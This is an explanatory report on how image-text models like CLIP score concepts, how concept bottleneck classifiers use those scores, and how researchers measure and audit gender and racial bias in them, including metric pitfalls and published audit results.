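# Social bias in the concept scores of image-text models, and in the classifiers built on them

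## How an image-text model scores a concept, and how a classifier uses the scores

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that turn a picture and a matching caption into similar lists of numbers. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. After training, such a model can score how well any written phrase, such as "a stove" or "a nurse", fits a picture, without anyone first collecting labelled pictures of stoves or nurses. Some classifiers take these scores as their only input.

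The scores can also depend on who is in the picture. A photograph of a kitchen may score higher for "a stove" when the person at the counter looks like a woman, even though the stove is the same. Gender, race and age are protected attributes, meaning social categories that should not improperly influence a decision. If the scores depend on these attributes, the decisions of a classifier built on the scores may too.

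### A score for any phrase

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of internet images and the text that accompanied them. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They built the query list starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

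CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector called an embedding. The image encoder produces a vector v, the text encoder produces a vector t, and CLIP rescales both to length one. Their similarity is the dot product v · t, which equals the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1.

Training works on batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. The model computes all N × N similarities between the images and the texts in a batch, and training raises the N that belong to true pairs and lowers the N² − N others. For a single image this amounts to a multiple-choice question with 32,768 captions on offer. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

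−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply small differences count. A mirror-image loss asks which image goes with each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues had started with a more obvious task, predicting the caption word by word, and gave it up because it learned too slowly.

This objective rewards the model for choosing the right caption using anything in the picture that helps, and doesn't separately check whether the thing named is visible. If captions about nurses mostly accompany pictures of women, then a woman's appearance is a useful clue to the word "nurse", whether or not she is wearing a uniform.

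From here on, the concept score is v · t, where t is the embedding of a phrase that names a concept. Some authors call it a concept activation. To classify an image, one writes a phrase for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and picks the class whose phrase scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on examples of the task. Radford and colleagues point out that the result is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

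A concept's score depends on the phrase used to describe it. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and the text encoder cannot tell which from the word alone. Using the template "A photo of a" instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded templates added another 3.5.

The raw scores are small and close together. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.25. Scores are informative when compared, either between two phrases for the same image or between two images for the same phrase. A score of 0.2 for "a stove" means very little by itself, and it does not mean a 20% chance that the image shows a stove.

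Differences this small can still change a classifier's output substantially. Suppose a picture scores 0.24 for "a photo of a nurse" and 0.22 for "a photo of a doctor". Radford and colleagues allowed the temperature to multiply similarities by at most 100. Multiplying by 100 turns the gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, and the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) then gives "nurse" about 88% and "doctor" about 12%. Classifiers that use many concepts often stretch the scores in another way. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean score over the training data and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.02, a difference of 0.01 between pictures of men and pictures of women would become a difference of 0.5 in the classifier's input.

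### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first turns an image into scores for named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and form, using human labels for training and no image-text model. For knee x-rays, the model predicted radiologists' grades for ten features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and used the predicted grades to predict the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and used them to predict which of 200 species the bird belonged to.

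The prediction is f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to concepts and f maps those concepts to the answer. If the model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices can correct that one value and see the diagnosis change. However, training the model requires someone to label every concept on the training images, and few datasets include these labels.

Image-text models removed that cost. The classifier of Tong and colleagues shows the steps. It recognises what people are doing, which is closer to the subject of this report than recognising birds. They used photographs of the 200 most common activities in imSitu, a dataset labelled by activity.

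For each activity, they first asked GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and a broader category it falls under. They then removed phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases too close in meaning to a class name, which would have put the answer among the inputs. That left 1,976 concepts, including "kettle", "soccer ball", "makeup brush" and "whiteboard". Finally, they dropped concepts that scored low even on their best-matching images.

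CLIP then scored every remaining concept on every image, so that each image became a vector s with one number per concept. The last layer, the head, maps this vector to the classes:

y = W s + b

Here y holds one value per class, W holds one weight for each pair of class and concept, and b holds one constant per class. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class. In one picture of someone frying food, the concepts "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven" contributed most to the class "frying".

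Training chooses W and b to minimise the classification error plus a penalty known as the elastic net:

λ [ (1 − α) · ½ ‖W‖₂² + α ‖W‖₁ ]

The term ‖W‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, while the squared term ‖W‖₂² discourages large weights. Tong and colleagues used α = 0.99, which puts nearly all of the penalty on the first term, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. The penalty is meant to make the classifier readable, since a person can read thirty weights but not two thousand.

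Most of this recipe comes from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), but the two methods differ in one way that matters for bias. Tong and colleagues feed CLIP's scores straight into the head, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues train a linear layer to reproduce those scores from the output of a different image network, the backbone, which they leave unchanged. For each concept, they adjust the layer until its outputs across all the training images follow the same pattern as CLIP's scores, with the highest-scoring images counting most. They discard concepts that the layer cannot match well enough, then fit a head with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, and the finished classifier runs without CLIP.

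LaBo (Language Guided Bottlenecks) uses CLIP's dot products directly as concept scores, which need no further training. To choose the concepts, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, cut the sentences into short phrases, and selected phrases that set the class apart from the others without repeating one another. The classifier passes its weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a concept can count more or less towards a class but never directly against it.

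*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) represents each concept as a direction in the backbone's embedding space and measures how far an image's embedding points in that direction. The direction for stripes, for example, can come from separating labelled pictures with stripes from pictures without, or from CLIP's text embedding of "stripes". With the text embedding, and CLIP as the backbone, the result is again a CLIP score up to scaling. The paper also offers a hybrid version, which adds a second predictor that uses the full embedding to recover accuracy lost by relying on the concepts alone. Because this predictor bypasses the bottleneck, the hybrid may use gender information even if the concepts exclude it.

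More recent variants drop the trained head. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues retrieve the phrases that best match an image from a bank of about five million. They then rebuild the image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few of those phrases' embeddings and classify the result zero-shot. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues learn a single projection that splits CLIP's own zero-shot score for a class into contributions from concepts.

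Whether a classifier uses CLIP's scores or a trained copy of them probably matters less for bias than one might hope. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that random mistakes in machine-made concept labels can cancel out during training, whereas consistent ones, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together, distort what the concept layer learns. A score that regularly rises when a woman is in the picture is a consistent mistake, and a copy can learn it if the backbone's features contain some information about gender. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini et al., 2025) compared concepts learned from models like CLIP with expert annotations and found that the two differ considerably on some tasks.

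People had a reason to expect this design to be fair. A classifier can recognise that someone is frying food from the pan and the stove, but a network trained directly on the pixels or on the full embedding can also use the person's face. The head of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) receives only a list of scores for concepts such as kettles and whiteboards, with no entry for facial features. Tong and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness", meaning that a rule cannot discriminate by gender if gender is not among its inputs. This approach would require no gender labels, and its protection would extend to attributes that the dataset never recorded, such as race and age in imSitu.

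The weakness of this design is that only the classifier head works without the face. The image encoder processes the whole picture, including the person, and the model computes every concept score from the single embedding that results. The score for "a stove" can therefore depend on the person's gender unless the encoder prevents it, even though the phrase is gender-neutral. Some concepts, such as "a necktie", correlate with one gender even when the model scores them correctly. These are proxy concepts. Many scores taken together may also carry information that none of the concept names express, which the literature calls information leakage.

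### Two senses of bias

Studies of these models use the word "bias" for two things. One is unequal performance, where a model recognises a concept more reliably in pictures of one group than of another. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of bias. It tests whether a model recognises each concept, such as a necktie, as well in pictures of women as in pictures of men, on the principle that a fair model should do about equally well for both.

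The other sense is spurious association, in which the model ties a group to a concept that the picture gives no grounds for. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines bias in this sense, looking at how strongly a web dataset links men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. The corresponding quantity for concept scores, here called the "score shift", is a difference in a concept's score between groups that the concept's presence in the images does not explain. A higher average score for "a necktie" in pictures of men, for example, may be correct if more of the men are wearing one.

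Either kind of bias can occur without the other. If CLIP added exactly 0.02 to the score of "a stove" whenever a woman was in the picture, the ranking of pictures within each gender would stay the same, so a measure based on those rankings would not detect the bias. Yet a head that used these scores would receive some information about gender with every image. Conversely, a model might miss many neckties on women, because they are tied or worn differently, and raise the score on other pictures of women just enough that the average scores for women and men match. Finding one kind of bias is therefore weak evidence about the other, and anyone who reports "no bias" has to specify which kind they tested.

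### What the labels of people can stand for

To compare groups, researchers have to sort the people in the images, and they can almost never ask those people directly. Tong and colleagues used the words annotators had chosen for the person performing the action. They classed an image as male if the person was called a "man", "boy" or "groom", and as female if the person was called a "woman", "girl" or "bride". Hall and colleagues used a similar method and kept only images with a single gender label. They call the label perceived gender because it is an outsider's impression, and they acknowledge that using two categories leaves out other genders and can misgender the people shown.

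Dataset builders take a similar position. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, records "perceived gender presentation" on the grounds that nobody can determine gender from an image alone. It also records perceived skin tone but warns against using it as a stand-in for race. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) describes such labels as approximations of how observers classify people, not objective facts about them.

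Observers do not agree very well about race. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images that an automatic classifier had already sorted. The annotators' agreement on race or ethnicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The classifier agreed with the humans almost as well, at 0.638. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) adds that annotators' own backgrounds affect which race they assign, and argues that "White" or "South Asian" may not mean the same thing in different face datasets.

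Gender labels are more consistent. In the same check, the classifier never labeled a person male whom the humans labeled female, or vice versa. But the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, which complicates a study of whether clothing concepts stand in for gender.

The labels are still useful. An image model has only appearance to go on, so it makes sense to ask whether it treats people differently according to how they look to an observer. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) recommends using such labels in aggregate, to compare a model's performance for people who present their gender differently. They can support a statement like "pictures of people whom annotators took for women score higher for this phrase", but not a claim about any individual's identity, or about non-binary people, whom most of these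 datasets leave out. Where annotators' errors are random, they mix the groups and make a measured difference smaller than the real one, so a small gap between two racial categories that observers often confuse is weak evidence of whether the model treats them differently.

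## How social bias in concept scores is measured

Once the people in a set of pictures have group labels, the obvious comparison is between the groups' average scores. Suppose "nurse" scores 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 on portraits of three women, and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 on portraits of three men. The women average 0.25 and the men 0.21, a gap of 0.04. Researchers often convert such a gap into an effect size. They may instead measure what a model does with the scores, such as which pictures a search returns, which classes the model predicts, and how often it is right. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, usually for reasons one can work out by hand.

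### The association effect size

A gap of 0.04 is hard to judge alone, because CLIP's scores all sit in a narrow range. The association effect size expresses the gap in units of the scores' own spread:

d = (mean score in group A − mean score in group B) / standard deviation of all the scores

For the six portraits, the standard deviation around the overall mean of 0.23 is 0.0216, so d = 0.04 / 0.0216 ≈ 1.85. (This is the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by five instead of six, gives 1.69.)

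The calculation began in psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and psychologists take faster sorting as a sign that two ideas are closely linked in the person's mind. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings computed from web text. Their word embedding association test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets an association

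s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

and the effect size is the mean of s over X minus the mean over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over both sets. With flowers and insects as targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, the effect size was 1.50, where the human test had given 1.35. For female and male names with family and career words it was 1.81, against 0.72 in people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warned against reading such pairs as a comparison of strength, since the spread in the human test is between people and the spread in theirs is between words.

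An audit of concept scores usually needs a test for one concept at a time. The same paper includes one, which divides a single word's association by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the attribute words. Replacing the attribute words with pictures of two groups gives the d above. Researchers call this version the single-category test, SC-WEAT or SC-EAT. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, applied it to CLIP with faces as the two groups and adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent" as the concepts. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) uses "single category" for a different test, which has one set of videos and two sets of attributes. It divides by the spread across the videos, so the resulting ratio is on a different scale.

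It also matters which encoder a test uses, because results from one may not hold for the other. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. Five tests used only images, eight used only text, and thirteen compared images with text, as a concept score does. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found a significant link between men and careers in CLIP's image embeddings. In its text embeddings, the significant results were for race and for gender and science, and the gender and science result ran against the stereotype. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, had CLIP label pictures of men and women, then ran WEAT on the labels' embeddings from the text encoder. This shows whether the labels are gendered words, but not how far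 a picture's score moved.

**The ceiling at 2.** When the two groups are the same size, the variance of all the scores splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + (gap / 2)²

The standard deviation is therefore always at least half the gap, so the effect size d can never exceed 2. It reaches 2 when there is no variation within the groups, however small the gap. If every woman's portrait scored 0.231 and every man's 0.230, the gap would be only 0.001 but d would be 2, higher than for the six portraits, whose gap was forty times as large. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound for WEAT and also concludes that shrinking the variation within groups can raise the effect size without making the groups any easier to tell apart.

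*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that with a single word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. For example, comparing "dog" and "cat" on "womanly" against "manly" gave a difference of 0.001 and an effect size of 2.0.

Papers often call d "Cohen's d" and use psychology's rule of thumb that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The usual Cohen's d, however, divides by the spread within groups and has no upper limit. That formula would give about 4.9 for the six portraits. The two versions give nearly the same value for small effects but differ widely for large ones.

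Whether a gap in scores changes a classifier's decision depends on the size of the gap compared with the margin between the competing concepts. An effect size for "nurse" doesn't take those other concepts into account. If "doctor" scores 0.23 on all six portraits, a zero-shot classifier with these two classes labels the three women nurses and the three men doctors. If "doctor" scores 0.18 instead, the classifier labels all six people nurses despite the gap. The effect size for "nurse" is 1.85 in both cases. A gap of only 0.001 could also separate the women from the men perfectly, if "doctor" scored 0.2305.

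Dividing by the spread is appropriate in one setting. Some concept bottleneck models, as in the method of Tapli and colleagues, standardise each score before it reaches the head, so the head receives the gap in standard deviations. But those standard deviations come from the whole training set, which includes images of objects and of people at varying distances. Scores on cropped portraits are likely to vary less, so an effect size measured on them will probably overstate the difference that reaches the head.

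A model can be biased and still have a low WEAT effect size. WEAT compares X with Y, so the effect size is zero if both sets lean equally towards men. Opposite leanings can also cancel within a set, and the single-category test has the same problem when averaged over several concepts. *The SAME score* (2022) concludes that a high effect size is good evidence of bias but a low one means little, and that WEAT is a poor tool for ranking models or checking whether a correction worked.

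The choice of attribute words also affects the measured bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". They also proved that WEAT can indicate bias for a neutral word if the attribute words differ in frequency. The proof covers older word embeddings and doesn't automatically apply to CLIP, but it is surely still good advice to try several wordings with CLIP.

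With CLIP, the phrase around the concept can also create gaps between groups. Hausladen and colleagues found that "a photo of a person" already scored higher for Asian women and lower for Black men than for the other groups they tested, so a gap for "a photo of a friendly person" is partly a gap for "person". They removed this part by subtracting, for each picture, the score of the same sentence without the adjective. This correction is right for measuring what "friendly" adds, but the head of a concept bottleneck model normally gets the uncorrected score, so anyone studying such a classifier should report both the corrected and uncorrected scores.

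### MaxSkew@k

Where the model ranks pictures for a search, one can count who appears at the top. For a query and a group a,

Skew@k = ln (share of group a among the top k results / target share of group a)

and MaxSkew@k is the largest of these values over the groups. If 70 of the first 100 results for "a smart person" show men, and the pool is half men, the skew for men is ln(0.7 / 0.5) ≈ 0.34. For women it is ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ −0.51. The maximum is 0.34. Hausladen and colleagues take the measure from work by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) on LinkedIn's search for job candidates.

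*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead takes absolute values before choosing the largest, which gives the same list a score of 0.51. With two groups and a target of half each, the signed version can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the absolute version has no limit and becomes infinite if a group is absent from the results. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula, k and target.

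Measuring bias also requires choosing a target, which can be the group's share of the pool or an equal share for every group. The two targets give different results when the pool is unbalanced.

MaxSkew uses the order of the scores and ignores the size of the differences between them. The portraits with a gap of 0.001 would produce a ranking with every woman above every man, and a cut halfway down would give the maximum skew. That suits a search engine, whose users see only the order. But a concept bottleneck model has no top k, and its head responds to the size of the differences. The value of MaxSkew also depends on the choice of k. If k is the whole pool and the target is the pool's own make-up, the skew is zero regardless of the scores.

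A related measure, NDKL, does not require a single cutoff. For every position i in the list, it compares the mix of groups in the top i items with the target mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another). It then averages these divergences with weights proportional to 1 / log₂(i + 1), so that early positions count most. Papers describe zero as the ideal, but no real list quite reaches it, because the first position alone always contains a single group.

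Measured bias can depend more on the pool of pictures than on the model. For one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, Zhang and colleagues report a gender MaxSkew of 0.218 on FairFace and 0.114 on UTKFace, which are both collections of faces, and 0.478 on FACET, which has full-body photographs. In an evenly split pool, the first two values would mean that 62% and 56% of the results are one gender. The third means that the favoured group gets about 1.6 times its target share. Full-body photographs show clothes, tools and workplaces, so some of the extra skew on FACET may be correct retrieval. Changing the pictures can even change which of two models measures as more biased.

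Skew can also be noisy. Zhao and colleagues searched 1,000 photographs using captions rewritten to be gender-neutral, and took the first 100 results. For an unmodified CLIP model, skew averaged 0.172 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.099. Comparing a single run before a proposed fix with a single run after it would therefore give very little evidence of whether the fix worked.

### Demographic disparity in predicted classes

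For a classifier, one can skip the scores and compare how often it predicts each class for each group. The average demographic disparity, ΔDP, is

ΔDP = (1 / C) Σ_c | P(prediction = c | group 1) − P(prediction = c | group 0) |

where C is the number of classes. Unlike the effect size, it takes the margins between concepts into account. A shift that never changes the winning class contributes nothing, and a tiny one that often does contributes a lot.

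Averaging ΔDP over classes can hide gaps in individual classes. Suppose a model that chooses among 52 occupations predicts "nurse" for 10% of women and 4% of men, "doctor" for 5% of women and 11% of men, and each other occupation equally often for women and men. The gaps for "nurse" and "doctor" are 0.06 each, but the average over all classes is 0.12/52 ≈ 0.0023, which looks negligible. A report of ΔDP should list the largest gaps by class next to the average.

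The formula also gives ΔDP a low maximum. Each group's prediction rates add up to 1, so the absolute differences can't sum to more than 2, and with 52 classes ΔDP can't exceed 2/52, or 3.8 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues print this formula for their tests on FACET's 52 occupations but report values between 11 and 12 for three unmodified models, which can't be percentages from the formula as printed. Perhaps they calculated differences in accuracy between groups within the same class, since they describe bias that way elsewhere and such differences could reach 11 points. Their numbers may still be useful for comparing methods within the paper, but they shouldn't be compared with ΔDP values from other papers.

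A more basic objection is that ΔDP is calculated without the true labels. If 30% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% of the men are, a classifier that makes no mistakes has a ΔDP of 20 points on "nurse". ΔDP is evidence against the model only if it exceeds the gap in the true labels. Measures of bias amplification compare the two gaps directly.

### Gaps in accuracy and average precision

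The remaining approach starts with pictures whose true label is a given class and measures how often the model is right for each group. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, did this for rooms instead of people. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of 2023, name the type of room in photographs that families in 54 countries had taken of their homes. It was right for 43% of the pictures from countries at the lowest level of the Human Development Index and 91% of those from countries at the highest.

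A concept score can be judged right or wrong only after someone sets a threshold, but average precision needs no threshold. It ranks the pictures from highest score to lowest. At each picture that contains the concept, it takes the fraction of pictures up to and including that one that contain the concept. It then averages those fractions. For example, if two of four pictures of men contain neckties and those two rank first and second, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/2, and average precision is 1. If two of four pictures of women contain neckties and those two rank second and fourth, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/4, and average precision is 0.5, so the score is worse at finding neckties on women.

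A constant shift in one group's scores changes an effect size but not average precision, which is computed from a separate ranking of each group. Applying a single threshold to everyone would also reveal the shift, through extra false positives in one group and extra false negatives in the other.

Average precision also depends on how common the concept is. Ranking pictures at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of pictures that contain the concept. If 40% of the men wear neckties and 5% of the women do, even a useless score gets about 0.40 for men and 0.05 for women, so part of any measured gap comes from this difference in frequency. Drawing samples in which the concept is equally common in both groups removes this effect, but it leaves fewer pictures to measure with. It also can't correct for pictures that are harder for other reasons, such as poor light or a necktie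 half hidden by a scarf.

### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of pictures will differ a little, so a gap between women and men could be due to chance. There are 20 ways to divide six portraits into two groups of three, and the division into women and men gives the largest gap in that direction. Chance alone would produce this result one time in 20, so the effect size of 1.85, though close to the maximum possible, only just reaches the usual 5% significance level.

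WEAT has included a permutation test since the start. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to calibrate an average over many phrases. The researchers compared 220 cropped faces, half labelled male and half female, with short phrases describing work, and took the absolute gap between the male and female mean scores for each phrase. These absolute gaps average above zero even when gender plays no part, so they need a baseline. The researchers built one, called a label-swap null, by repeatedly splitting the pooled faces at random into two groups and recomputing the average. The baseline matters most for small samples, where chance gaps are larger. If scores for a phrase have a standard deviation of 0.02, random groups of 110 faces differ by about 0.002 on average, and random groups of ten by about 0.007.

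They also computed a bootstrap interval for each gap by resampling the faces in each group, with replacement, 1,000 times and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. For whole categories of work, they resampled the phrases instead. The method is sound, but the printed results are not usable because several intervals exclude their own estimates, and a gap of 1.18 for domestic labour is far too large for a difference between CLIP similarities.

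A confidence interval computed by resampling faces accounts for chance in which faces were sampled, but it does not account for the choice of phrases or for errors in the group labels. A label-swap test checks whether the two sets of pictures are interchangeable, and they may differ for reasons unrelated to gender. If the women in the sample smile more, the test will find a significant gap for "friendly", and adding more pictures of the same kind will make the gap more significant.

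### Choosing the pictures

Ordinary photographs show people in settings, and the setting can affect a picture's concept score. In a second experiment, Greene and colleagues used CLIP on the same photographs of homes, none of which contained people. They subtracted each picture's average similarity to 20 negative words, such as "grief", from its average similarity to 20 positive ones, such as "peace". The result rose with family income. It also rose with a country's level of development, from −0.0026 for the lowest group of countries to 0.0027 for the highest. If people from one group appear more often in poorer homes, an auditor could mistake the effect of the background for an effect of their faces.

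Cropped portraits remove most of the setting. They also don't contain objects like stoves, so a gap between groups in the scores for "a stove" can't come from actual stoves. But a classifier of activities doesn't receive such pictures, and how CLIP scores "a stove" on a bare face may not predict how it scores a kitchen with a person in it. Measuring bias in those scores requires photographs in context, matched as closely as possible on everything except the person.

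Scoring a concept with a known answer is a useful check on the method. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used 50 FairFace portraits per group. For "beard", the scores of men and women differed strongly, with a largest distance of 0.653 between their cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For "person", Latino and Caucasian faces showed no significant difference, with a distance of 0.16. The "beard" result shows that the test can find a real difference. The "person" result is weaker evidence, because samples of 50 can easily miss a small difference.

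Because portraits still vary in expression, light and angle, Hausladen and colleagues used synthetic faces that Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) had made with an image generator. Each of 100 starting faces has six versions, one for each combination of three races and two genders, that are otherwise as similar as possible. Further images change the age, smile, lighting or head position of each version, one at a time, for 18,000 images in all. Nine people rated each image on each attribute to check that the changes had worked.

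The researchers sampled pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and measured how much the scores changed. Smiling changed the scores for social traits more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. When the researchers repeated their analysis on FairFace and UTKFace, two datasets of ordinary face photographs, group differences that had been clear in the synthetic faces became less clear or disappeared. Uncontrolled variation can therefore hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one, so a null result on ordinary photographs may not mean that bias is absent.

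Synthetic faces have their own flaws. In this set, the backgrounds are a few per cent darker for women, and the clothes are a few per cent darker for men. Changing the gender of a face also changes its hair and beard, so "gender" here means all the features that the generator changes along with it. Finding no bias with faces also doesn't rule out bias involving rooms, tools or uniforms.

### What a gap can mean

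A gap that remains after these controls can have several explanations. The concept may be more common in one group, as beards are among men, and the score should reflect that. The pictures may also reproduce a correlation in the world, such as women being photographed next to stoves more often than men. Or the score may depend on the person's appearance even though nothing in the picture shows the concept, as when "nurse" scores higher on a plain portrait of a woman than on one of a man.

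Suppose 60% of the pictures of women and 20% of the pictures of men contain a stove, and CLIP gives 0.25 to every picture with a stove and 0.18 to every picture without one. The women average 0.222 and the men 0.194. This gap of 0.028 is entirely correct, because it comes only from the difference in how often stoves appear. Comparing women with men separately among the pictures with a stove and the pictures without one shows this, since both gaps are zero. If women still scored 0.01 higher within each set, that 0.01 would be the score shift. This comparison requires someone to label every picture for the concept, which may be why the other measures are more popular.

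| Measure | Changes with how common the concept is in each group | Registers a constant shift in one group's scores | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size d | Yes, unless no picture contains the concept | Yes | No |
| MaxSkew@k | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, if the order changes | No |
| ΔDP | Yes | Only if the predicted class changes | No |
| Accuracy gap among pictures that show the class | No | Only if the predicted class changes | Yes |
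| Average precision within each group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score gap with the concept present, and with it absent | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the last row doesn't fully isolate an association with no visual basis, because stoves may be larger or closer to the camera in the women's pictures. Ruling that out requires matching the pictures or changing only the person in them.

Researchers also disagree about which gaps count as bias. Hausladen and colleagues use a neutral standard, so they count a higher "CEO" score for men as bias even though most chief executives of large American firms are men. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" for any regularity a model has learned and "prejudice" for the harmful ones, which they think nobody can identify without looking at the consequences. Across 50 American occupations, they found a correlation of 0.90 between how female an occupation's word vector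 was and the percentage of women in that occupation. They call this kind of association veridical, meaning true to the world. Mandal and colleagues likewise compare their associations with median salaries and women's share of each job. Schröder and colleagues accept a female association for "aunt", which is female by definition, but not for "nurse".

A concept score is supposed to describe one picture, and a concept bottleneck model is supposed to list what that picture shows. Its scores should therefore be judged against the neutral standard, after accounting for whether the concept is present, rather than against the world's frequencies. A model that reproduces those frequencies has made no error about the population, but they don't determine what a particular picture shows. Because most nurses are women, an unknown woman is somewhat more likely to be a nurse, but that doesn't mean her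 portrait shows a uniform. The presence of "a stove" is easy to check in principle. For "friendly" or "competent", there are no labels of presence, only annotators' impressions, which may carry the same stereotype as the score.

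## What audits have found in the scores

OpenAI ran the first audit of CLIP, and Radford and colleagues included its main results in the paper that introduced the model. In the audit, described in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 portraits from FairFace zero-shot, choosing one of 21 labels for each. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, such as "Indian man". A portrait gives no grounds for the other seven, of which three were about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were not human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

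CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of all the portraits, but to 14.4% of the portraits of Black people. The next highest rate was 7.6%, for Indian people. CLIP assigned a crime label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Crime labels were most common for White people (24.9%) and Indian people (24.4%), followed by Middle Eastern people (19.7%) and Black people (16.4%), and least common for East Asian people (1.3%).

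The choice of labels may explain the surprisingly high rate for White people. A portrait gets the label "criminal" only if that label scores higher than all the others. Suppose "criminal" scores 0.22 on every portrait, "Black man" scores 0.24 on Black men, and "white man" scores 0.21 on White men. If no other label scores higher, the classifier labels every White man a criminal and no Black man, even though "criminal" scores the same for both groups. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* that, in OpenAI's tests, White faces did match "white" less strongly than other groups' faces matched their own labels.

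Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the label set matters by adding a single label, "child". The share of people aged 10 to 19 given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people over 70 fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%. The score for "criminal" was the same in both runs. Concepts in a concept bottleneck model don't compete as these labels do, because the head receives each score separately, so these percentages don't reliably show how far the score itself shifts.

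### Crime labels in later models

*DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing ways to select training data, repeated OpenAI's test on its two best models. One was trained on filtered web images with blurred faces, and the other was also trained on outside collections with unblurred faces. The table shows the percentage of FairFace portraits in each group that received a crime label.

| Group | OpenAI's CLIP | *DataComp*, filtered web images | *DataComp*, with outside images |
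|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
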